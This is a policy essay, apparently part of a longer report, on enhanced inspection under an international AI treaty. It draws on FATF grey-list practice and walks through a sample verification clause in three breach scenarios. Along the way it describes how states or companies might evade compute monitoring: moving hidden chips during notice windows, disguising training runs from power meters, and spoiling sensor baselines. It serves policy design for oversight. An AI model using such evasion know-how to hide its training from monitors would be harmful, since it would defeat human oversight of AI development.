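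If a vote decides when extra inspection ends, the result often depends on the default, as it does when a council votes on whether to start an inspection. If a majority is needed to continue, the host's friends can end the inspection by abstaining, and if a majority is needed to stop, the host's rivals can prolong it by abstaining. Requiring consensus makes both problems worse, because one state can then block the decision. Russia could close the monitoring mission in Ukraine because renewal needed its consent. If stopping required consensus, a single rival could keep inspectors in place indefinitely.

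The default could change once the secretariat certifies that the host has completed the steps. Before then, the extra inspection would continue unless a large majority voted to stop it. Afterward, it would end within 30 days unless a majority voted to extend it for a limited time, based on stated evidence.

### The grey list

Governments already use a procedure of this kind against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, keeps a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. Countries on it have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, the review process behind the list began in 2007.

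Under FATF's procedures, experts from other countries first evaluate a country's laws and how well they work. The country qualifies for review if it gets poor ratings on 15 or more technical standards, among other criteria. It then normally has a year to improve before FATF names it publicly. If it has not done enough by then, a regional group of experts draws up an action plan in consultation with the country, whose government has to make a high-level commitment to carry it out.

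Côte d'Ivoire reached this stage on October 25, 2024, with a plan that covered financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Listed countries report their progress up to three times a year. If a country misses most of its deadlines, FATF can ask its members to have their banks check business with that country more closely, and can later call for countermeasures. In October 2026, FATF gave Vietnam until February to make tangible improvements, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

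Once the experts judge that a country has completed its plan, at least five people visit, normally for two days. They meet officials, private companies and a minister to check that the reforms are in place and likely to last. FATF found Côte d'Ivoire's plan substantially complete on June 19, 2026, and removed the country from the list on October 30. This last stage took 133 days, mainly because FATF makes these decisions only three times a year. Resident inspectors at a data centre could confirm most corrective steps within days.

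FATF also has an unusual rule for removing countries from its list. If the regional experts all agree that a country should leave, their proposal stands unless the whole membership agrees to change it. If the experts disagree, the country's status stays the same unless the membership reaches consensus. A government that wants to keep a rival on the list therefore has to prevent the experts from agreeing, because one government cannot block a proposal they all support. An AI agreement could copy this rule, but it should let a majority of experts from third countries decide. Otherwise one American expert could delay the end of China's extra inspection, or one Chinese expert could do the same to the United States.

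FATF's *grey list* (2026) had 22 members in June 2026. At its October meeting, FATF removed four and added none, leaving 18. The table shows how long these four spent on the list, along with three of the countries that left in October 2025.

| Country | Listed | Removed | Months on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | February 2021 | October 2025 | 56 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 | 48 |
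| Bulgaria | October 2023 | October 2026 | 36 |
| Nigeria | February 2023 | October 2025 | 32 |
| South Africa | February 2023 | October 2025 | 32 |
| Monaco | June 2024 | October 2026 | 28 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 | 24 |

The average of about three years leaves out countries that are still on the list. Haiti has been on it since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023, and all of their deadlines have passed. Burkina Faso's deadlines had also all passed a year before its release, as FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2024) shows. FATF can wait for late reforms. The parties to an AI agreement could wait as long for a country to fix a poor chip register, but not for it to account for missing chips.

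FATF's stricter "black list" contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. According to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, FATF will consider suspending countermeasures against Iran if it ratifies and implements two conventions in line with FATF's standards. Iran will stay on the list, however, until it has completed its whole action plan. Extra inspection could also end in stages. Inspectors could stop reading a company's messages once they had answered the question that justified reading them, and keep counting its chips for another six months.

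### Whether listing changes behaviour

By October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and jurisdictions and removed 85 of them after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. The removals do not by themselves show that listing worked, because FATF itself judges whether a country has improved, and some of the 85 might have reformed anyway. New laws and more prosecutions also do not prove that criminals are laundering less money.

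Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that such lists work through markets. Banks and investors may restrict capital to a listed country, which gives its government a reason to reform. Estimates of this effect vary. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) cites an IMF estimate that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller fall in banking and capital inflows, of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Another analysis found no significant link between listing and any of four measures of financial flows, perhaps because banks have better information about individual customers.

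Even if the last result is right, the list may change behaviour, because governments that expect to lose investment will try to get off it. But a threat that rests on a mistaken belief could weaken if governments learn the belief is wrong. It has also had little effect on Iran, which has failed to carry out most of its action plan since 2016. Enhanced inspection does not depend on how investors react, because the host government can see the inspections directly.

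The Inter-American Development Bank study also found that inflows recovered by only 40–70% after removal. Banks have reason to be slow, and the National Law Review advises American banks to reassess the risks instead of automatically relaxing their controls. Recovery could be faster under an AI agreement, because governments would control the main benefits. They could restore a host's chip deliveries and training permits on the day inspection ended, although customers who had moved their work to another country might not come back.

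### Weaker states

Poor countries are the most likely to end up on the grey list, according to research cited in RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*. A government that is struggling to provide food and basic security has few officials to spare for company registers. *No Country for Dirty Money* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) found that wealth and size were the main factors in how well countries complied with the rules. In October 2026, FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that evaluators had given low ratings to 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*).

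In response to the pressure on low-capacity countries, FATF (2024) decided to concentrate on three groups: its own members, high-income countries, and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. The least developed countries now face active review only if FATF agrees they pose a significant risk, and they can get two years to improve instead of one. FATF expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the next round.

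An AI agreement could not exempt small countries in the same way, because a hidden cluster is as dangerous in a poor country as in a rich one. But a poor member with few clerks would probably have more discrepancies in its records and take longer to correct them. It should get help and extra time with its paperwork, but no extra time to admit inspectors to a suspected site.

Economic interests can also influence which countries are released from extra inspection. Japan lobbied FATF to take Myanmar off its black list, partly to make business easier for Japanese companies there, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *FATF促越南加快反洗钱改革 缅甸仍列黑名单*. FATF refused. Countries that sell chips to a suspected host, or rent its data centres, would have a similar reason to want the extra inspection to end.

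### After a false alarm

If the 600 chips turn out to have burnt out, as the host said, the extra inspection should end at once, without a list of steps. The secretariat should then publish the cause of the alarm at least as prominently as it published the suspicion.

The host also needs a way to challenge a faulty report before it comes out. FATF allows two weeks for objections to many of its reports, but it reviews a concern only if at least two parties other than the country being assessed raise it. In an agreement between two countries, no third party could object, so the host should be able to start a review alone.

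Compensation should cover losses the host can document. For a centre with 20,000 H100s, five idle days cost about $2.7 million in lost chip value. A common fund could pay this, but an accuser who acted in bad faith should pay instead. Compensation might tempt an operator with few customers to set off alarms and collect money for chips that would have stood idle anyway. The fund should therefore pay nothing if the host caused the alarm, even by accident, such as by recording a delivery twice. Payment cannot undo the exposure of a secret, which is another reason to keep the first visits light.

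If a sensor was at fault, technicians should correct it and check the same model at other sites. They should be slower to change the alarm threshold. In the earlier example of power readings, the highest threshold produced hardly any false alarms but would probably have missed the forbidden run. If the secretariat raised the threshold after every false alarm, the system would soon detect almost nothing. Before any change, the secretariat should test the new setting on recorded data with the power use of a simulated forbidden run added.

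An accuser could also keep an innocent rival under inspection by making one request after another. A limit such as losing the right to ask after two visits that find nothing would punish honest accusers too. If 4% of unconfirmed alarms were real, an honest accuser acting on them would be wrong twice in a row 92% of the time. If 76% of confirmed alarms were real, this would still happen about 6% of the time. The limit should instead apply to requests that add no new evidence. FATF similarly requires a member that nominates a country for review to have direct and specific knowledge and to submit supporting material. After two visits that find nothing, the secretariat could also have to agree that the accuser's evidence is new before another visit goes ahead.

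### Repeat breaches

FATF's monitoring does not stop completely when a country leaves the grey list. Countries continue to work with regional bodies before their next evaluation. If a country substantially weakens its rules again, another member can nominate it for review, and FATF can put it straight into active review without the usual year to improve. An AI agreement could likewise skip the early stages for a country that commits a second serious breach within, say, five years. Inspectors would return with the access they had when they left, without another round of requests for clarification first.

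The second stay should also be longer, but the evidence alone justifies only a modest increase. If a repeat breach raises the initial chance that the host is still cheating from 30% to 60%, inspectors in the earlier example need nine clean months instead of six to bring that chance down to 2%. Any further time serves only to deter, and drafters should decide openly how much to add.

Counting minor breaches needs more care, because large countries have more chances to make mistakes. Suppose each declared site has a 2% chance per year of an honest minor breach, and the clause treats two in one year as a repeat. A country with 100 sites would count as a repeat offender in about 60% of years, and a country with five sites in fewer than 1%. It would be fairer to count only repeats at the same site or with the same cause, and to treat deliberate deception as serious the first time.

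Old breaches should eventually lapse, or the clause would have the same flaw as the tax scheme whose strictest group nobody could leave.

### The information inspectors have collected

By the end of enhanced inspection, the secretariat may hold chip registers, floor plans, interview notes, messages between researchers and perhaps some code. The host will want all of it destroyed. But if the secretariat destroys everything, it will have nothing to compare new evidence against after a second breach, and nobody will be able to check whether its first finding was right.

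The secretariat could use corrected chip registers in baseline inspection, since the host had to declare those chips anyway. It should return or delete material that had nothing to do with the suspicion. It should keep evidence of the breach for as long as a further breach would count as a repeat. After a false alarm, it needs to keep only a short account of the cause.

Sensitive files such as code can stay in the host country. The secretariat would keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters computed from the file that does not reveal its contents. If a dispute reopened, the host would produce the file and the secretariat would check it against the fingerprint, which would not match if anyone had altered the file. The host could still claim to have lost the file, so the clause should require a second copy under joint seal and treat the loss of both copies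 as obstruction.

None of this works for information that has already reached another government. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would receive everything the technical body learned, and neither could prove later that it had deleted its copies. Inspectors will also remember what they saw. The secretariat can bar them for some years from working for a rival's AI companies or intelligence services, but it would have to pay them enough to accept the ban and would have trouble detecting violations.

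## A sample clause applied to three breaches

Rules on triggers, visits, refusal and release have to work together, sometimes within a day, so drafters should write them as one clause and test it on particular cases. A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A argues that improvising would be dangerous because experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become a threat, whereas radar can detect a nuclear launch. The critic points to the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure is supposed to reach results that the balance of power alone would not.

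The clause below is invented for illustration, not taken from any treaty or published draft. It assumes the MIRI draft's limits, which require training runs above 10²² FLOP to be reported and ban those above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also assumes a council of 15 states, including the United States and China, and a secretariat that keeps inspectors in every region.

### The clause, paragraph by paragraph

> 1. The Secretariat shall notify the host Party within 2 hours of recording an anomaly. Enhanced inspection shall begin without a vote or an accusation:
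> (a) at Level 1, if the Secretariat has no verified explanation 24 hours after the notice;
> (b) at Level 2, if a second check shows that a breach is more likely than not;
> (c) at Level 3, if monitors establish a serious breach by the host Party, or the host Party obstructs them.
> A company's breach shall not lead to Level 3 if the host Party did not know of it and stops it within 12 hours of the Secretariat's request.

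The trigger is automatic, so nobody has to accuse a powerful state. The case for a vote is that governments are more likely to enforce a decision they have made themselves. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO, 2023) gives the suspected state up to 72 hours to explain and the council 96 hours to decide. 10,000 H100s could complete three forbidden runs in 96 hours. The clause's last sentence rewards governments that stop a company quickly, but it also gives officials a reason not to ask what their companies are doing.

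> 2. The Secretariat shall begin a second check within 12 hours of recording the anomaly, using different staff, records and instruments. If two unrelated pieces of evidence suggest an undeclared site, Level 1 shall begin at once.

A second check protects honest hosts from false alarms, but it also gives a cheat more time. If the drafters mainly fear a run that takes a day, they could reasonably act on the first alarm and apologise if it proves false. They could also restrict the evidence that can justify a request. The test-ban treaty accepts only data from its monitoring network and technical information from states' own sensors. The sample clause also accepts supplier records and whistleblowers' reports, because sensors may miss a few racks in a warehouse.

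> 3. The Secretariat may send:
> (a) at Level 1, up to 6 monitors, to count chips and read the relevant records;
> (b) at Level 2, up to 22 monitors to each site concerned, and these monitors may also read logs, question staff and require training there to stop;
> (c) at Level 3, up to 22 monitors to each of five sites, with the same powers.
> Monitors shall examine only what bears on the anomaly or breach.

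Fixing the size of the inspection team in advance prevents an argument about it while evidence disappears. However, a warehouse and a campus with 500,000 chips need very different teams, which is a good reason to let the secretariat set the number. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this, according to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

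> 4. The host Party shall admit monitors within 12 hours of notice at a declared site and within 24 hours at any other site. It may shield unrelated secrets if it offers another way to answer the monitors' question within the same period. No monitor shall be a national of the host Party or of a Party that supplied the evidence.

Twelve hours is demanding but realistic for declared sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A longer deadline would give a host time to cover its secrets, and it might then accept visits it would otherwise refuse. The nationality rule, which comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, should reduce the fear of spies. But it also excludes American and Chinese experts, including many of the people who know the hardware best, whenever one of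 those countries supplies evidence against the other.

> 5. The Council may stop a measure only by a vote of three quarters of its voting members within 12 hours of the notice. The host Party and any Party that supplied the evidence shall not vote. Preparations shall continue during the vote.

If one government supplies the evidence, 13 of the 15 members can vote, and stopping the inspection takes 10 votes. An inspection could go ahead even if nine of the 13 opposed it, and those nine might do little to help if the host then refused entry. Under the test-ban treaty's compromise, the council must approve an inspection before it starts. The inspectors report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority votes within 72 hours to stop it.

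> 6. If the host Party misses an access deadline, the Secretariat shall record obstruction. The host Party shall then receive no new AI chips or training permits, and shall lose a tenth of its other benefits under the Agreement every 7 days. The Council may end these losses at any time by a three-quarters vote. They shall end within 48 hours of full access.

The losses start automatically because a suspect's allies could otherwise prevent them. But a host with an unrelated military secret may be unable to back down, and a weekly penalty could push it to leave the agreement. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, the member states decide whether to restrict a state's rights after that state has ignored a request to correct the problem. They can consider its reasons, but they can also do nothing.

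> 7. Level 1 shall end once the Secretariat verifies an explanation. If the Secretariat has not verified one after 7 days, Level 2 shall apply. Levels 2 and 3 shall end 7 days after the Secretariat certifies that the host Party has completed the corrective steps and passed six inspections in a row, at least 7 days apart, with no unexplained anomaly. A majority of voting members may extend them once, for 90 days, on stated evidence.

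Release depends on inspections, so a host cannot just wait for a date. But a host that cannot complete the steps might never be released, which is the best argument for a final deadline. A test-ban inspection lasts at most 60 days, or 130 with an extension. The test-ban treaty also protects the host better, because only a two-thirds vote of the council can overrule inspectors who want to leave.

### Case 1: a clerk's mistake

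Site A has declared 20,000 H100s, but monitors find 200 fewer because a clerk entered a delivery for Site B, another declared data centre, in Site A's register.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Monitors finish a full count at Site A and find 19,800 chips |
| 2 | The secretariat sends the host the 200 missing serial numbers |
| 12 | Two other officials start comparing the register with the manufacturer's delivery records |
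| 26 | The host is still searching its files, so Level 1 begins with four extra monitors |
| 30 | The delivery records show that the chips went to Site B, and the secretariat gives notice of a visit there |
| 42 | The monitors enter Site B |
| 46 | They have found all 200 serial numbers |
| 48 | The secretariat accepts the explanation, and Level 1 ends |

The secretariat does nearly all the work, and no government has to accuse another. The host has still broken its duty to keep an accurate register, so the secretariat records a minor breach and asks for a correction. Twenty such mistakes a year would take only 1,760 hours of the extra monitors' time, about one person's working year.

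Following up on a mistake like this is worthwhile because 200 H100s could complete a forbidden run in about 58 days, well within the 90 days that the MIRI draft allows between register updates.

The clause fails here because the monitors can establish that the chips are at Site B now, but not that they were there last week. The host had 40 hours between the first notice and the visit to Site B. If it had been hiding the 200 chips in a warehouse, it could have moved them to Site B by lorry in that time and blamed a clerk.

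Site B's electricity records may settle the question, because 200 H100s at full load draw about 140 kilowatts, but the records will not help if the host says the chips were still in their boxes. Footage from cameras at the gate would be better evidence. Until cameras are in place, the clause should let the secretariat post someone at the gates of the country's other declared sites as soon as chips go missing.

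### Case 2: a company's secret run

A company secretly starts training a model on 10,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a declared data centre. The run passes the reporting limit after 17 minutes and would pass the ban threshold after 28 hours. The company plans to train for 84 hours in total, reaching 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its government does not know about the run.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts |
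| 1 | After repeated alarms from a power meter, the secretariat records an anomaly |
| 3 | The secretariat notifies the government, and the company tells officials that it is only serving customers |
| 13 | Two inspectors start checking job logs and network traffic |
| 20 | They find an unreported training run, so Level 2 begins and the secretariat asks the government to stop it |
| 28 | The run passes 10²⁴ FLOP |
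| 32 | The government stops the run at 1.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 22 monitors enter the site |

The alarm in the first hour is plausible but unproven. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that measures a whole facility's power. Training on many chips alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which gives the power use a rhythm. With five minutes of readings and a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs that the operator did not try to hide.

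A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate still means about three false alarms a day at every honest site. The secretariat therefore has to wait for repeated alarms. A stricter test that combined a day's readings raised a false alarm on only three of 2,000 simulated honest days. But the meter detects training by its rhythm, and some other programs and control equipment have a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility.

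A sensor on the chip's power supply could serve as the second check. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one chip drew during permitted work, then looked for anything different. The method caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the main test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, sensors on all 20,000 chips would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so the secretariat would have to count alarms only when many chips raised them at once. A flawed recording of the permitted work can also stop the monitor from detecting hidden training, with no warning that it has failed.

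Even a good sensor is a poor second check on a power meter because both measure electricity, so an undeclared but lawful physics simulation could set off both. The inspectors who read the logs and traffic at hour 13 provide more independent evidence, although they take longer.

The government is responsible for stopping the run, so it needs a law that lets officials act at once. The test-ban treaty requires each state to prohibit companies and individuals on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do. A prohibition alone may not be enough, because the company would finish the run first if the government needed a court order that took three days.

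The 22 monitors can establish how large the run was, which chips it used and probably who approved it, but they cannot rule out that an official heard about it in a private conversation. Inspection stays at Level 2 because the government stopped the run within 12 hours of the request and nobody has shown that the government knew about the run. If weekly inspections begin on day 8 and find nothing, the sixth falls on day 43 and the extra monitors leave about a week later.

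The clause stops the run about four hours after the ban takes effect, which is too late. Starting the second check at hour 3 instead of hour 13 would have stopped the run at hour 22, with 0.78 × 10²⁴ FLOP complete. Starting that early would require inspectors at or very near every large data centre, day and night.

The clause also has no rule for what happens to the model. Monitors should put it under joint seal until the parties decide whether to delete it, but an employee may already have taken a copy. A company that worked harder to hide its run might not trigger the alarm. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues simulated escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but training an equally good small model with it took 93% more computation.

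### Case 3: a locked gate

The secretariat suspects that a warehouse contains 2,000 undeclared H100s, enough to complete a forbidden run in 140 hours. It has delivery papers from a cooling-equipment maker and an infrared image from another government. Baker and colleagues list suppliers' documents and infrared images as ways to find hidden data centres. They expect images to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, but here the host refuses an inspection.

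| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretariat judges that the two pieces of evidence are unrelated |
| 2 | It notifies the host, and Level 1 begins |
| 14 | Six of the 13 voting members have tried to stop the visit, four fewer than they needed |
| 20 | Six monitors land in the country |
| 26 | Soldiers keep them away from the warehouse, and the secretariat records obstruction |
| 27 | Level 3 begins, and the host loses access to new chips and training permits |
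| 140 | A run that began at hour 0 would now be complete |
| 194 | The host loses the first tenth of its other benefits |

Everyone except the host follows the clause. The secretariat now has authority to send 110 monitors to five sites, but no monitor gets into the warehouse, and the host may turn them away from its declared data centres too. Governments can watch lorries and measure heat from outside. They can prove that the host obstructed the inspectors, but not that it has a hidden cluster.

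Refusal is some evidence of guilt, though less than angry governments may think. Suppose the chance of a hidden cluster was 50% beforehand, and that 90% of guilty hosts would refuse entry. If 40% of innocent hosts would also refuse, because the building contains military secrets, the chance of a hidden cluster rises to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20) ≈ 69%.

The secretariat could learn more by offering a less intrusive visit. In exceptional cases, the chemical convention allows a host to admit only individual inspectors to parts of a site. One inspector from a third country could walk through the warehouse and report only whether it contained AI servers. If only 10% of innocent hosts refused this offer but 90% of guilty ones still did, a refusal would raise the chance that the host was guilty to 90%, though inspectors would still have no access to the site.

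Stricter wording would not open the warehouse either. The same soldiers would still block it if drafters cut the deadline from 24 hours to six, authorised 500 monitors or abolished the vote.

Whether the host admits inspectors depends on what it expects to lose. In the earlier calculation, a state stood to lose benefits worth 40 if it refused inspection and lost 10 if it accepted. With those values and no threat of attack, an innocent host admits inspectors only if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the others will withdraw the benefits. If the warehouse contains a secret project worth 100 to the host, the host will refuse even if it is certain to lose all the benefits.

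The losses end within 48 hours if the host grants full access. Level 3 continues until the host has also completed the corrective steps and passed six inspections. If the host never grants full access, the measures last until the Council ends them or the host leaves the agreement. The remaining choices, such as wider sanctions or the remote halt of declared chips that Astral Codex Ten describes in Plan A, depend on what other governments are willing to risk.

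### A checklist for any proposed clause

Readers can ask these questions about any draft. They should answer each one first with a small country as the host, and then with the United States or China.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Who can prevent the inspection? | The suspected state or one ally can block it alone |
| How long is it from the first alarm to entry, counting every step? | The cluster that the drafters fear most could finish a run in that time |
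| How independent is the second check? | Both checks use the host's register or the same kind of sensor |
| Do the extra measures answer the open question? | Monitors count chips when they need to know what the chips computed |
| Can the monitors really arrive on time? | The parties have not agreed on names, visas and money in advance |
| Can an innocent host protect its secrets? | Its only choices are full access and refusal |
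| What happens if a company breaks the rules? | The government has no legal power to stop a run the same day |
| What happens to a forbidden model? | The clause stops the training but leaves the company with the result |
| What does the host lose by refusing? | It could replace the lost benefits itself, or its allies could prevent the loss |
| How does an innocent host get released? | It must produce records that may not exist, or win a rival's consent |
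| What stops false accusations? | An accuser can keep making baseless requests without paying the costs or losing the right to ask |
| What if the inspectors still cannot get in? | The drafters have only written a shorter deadline |
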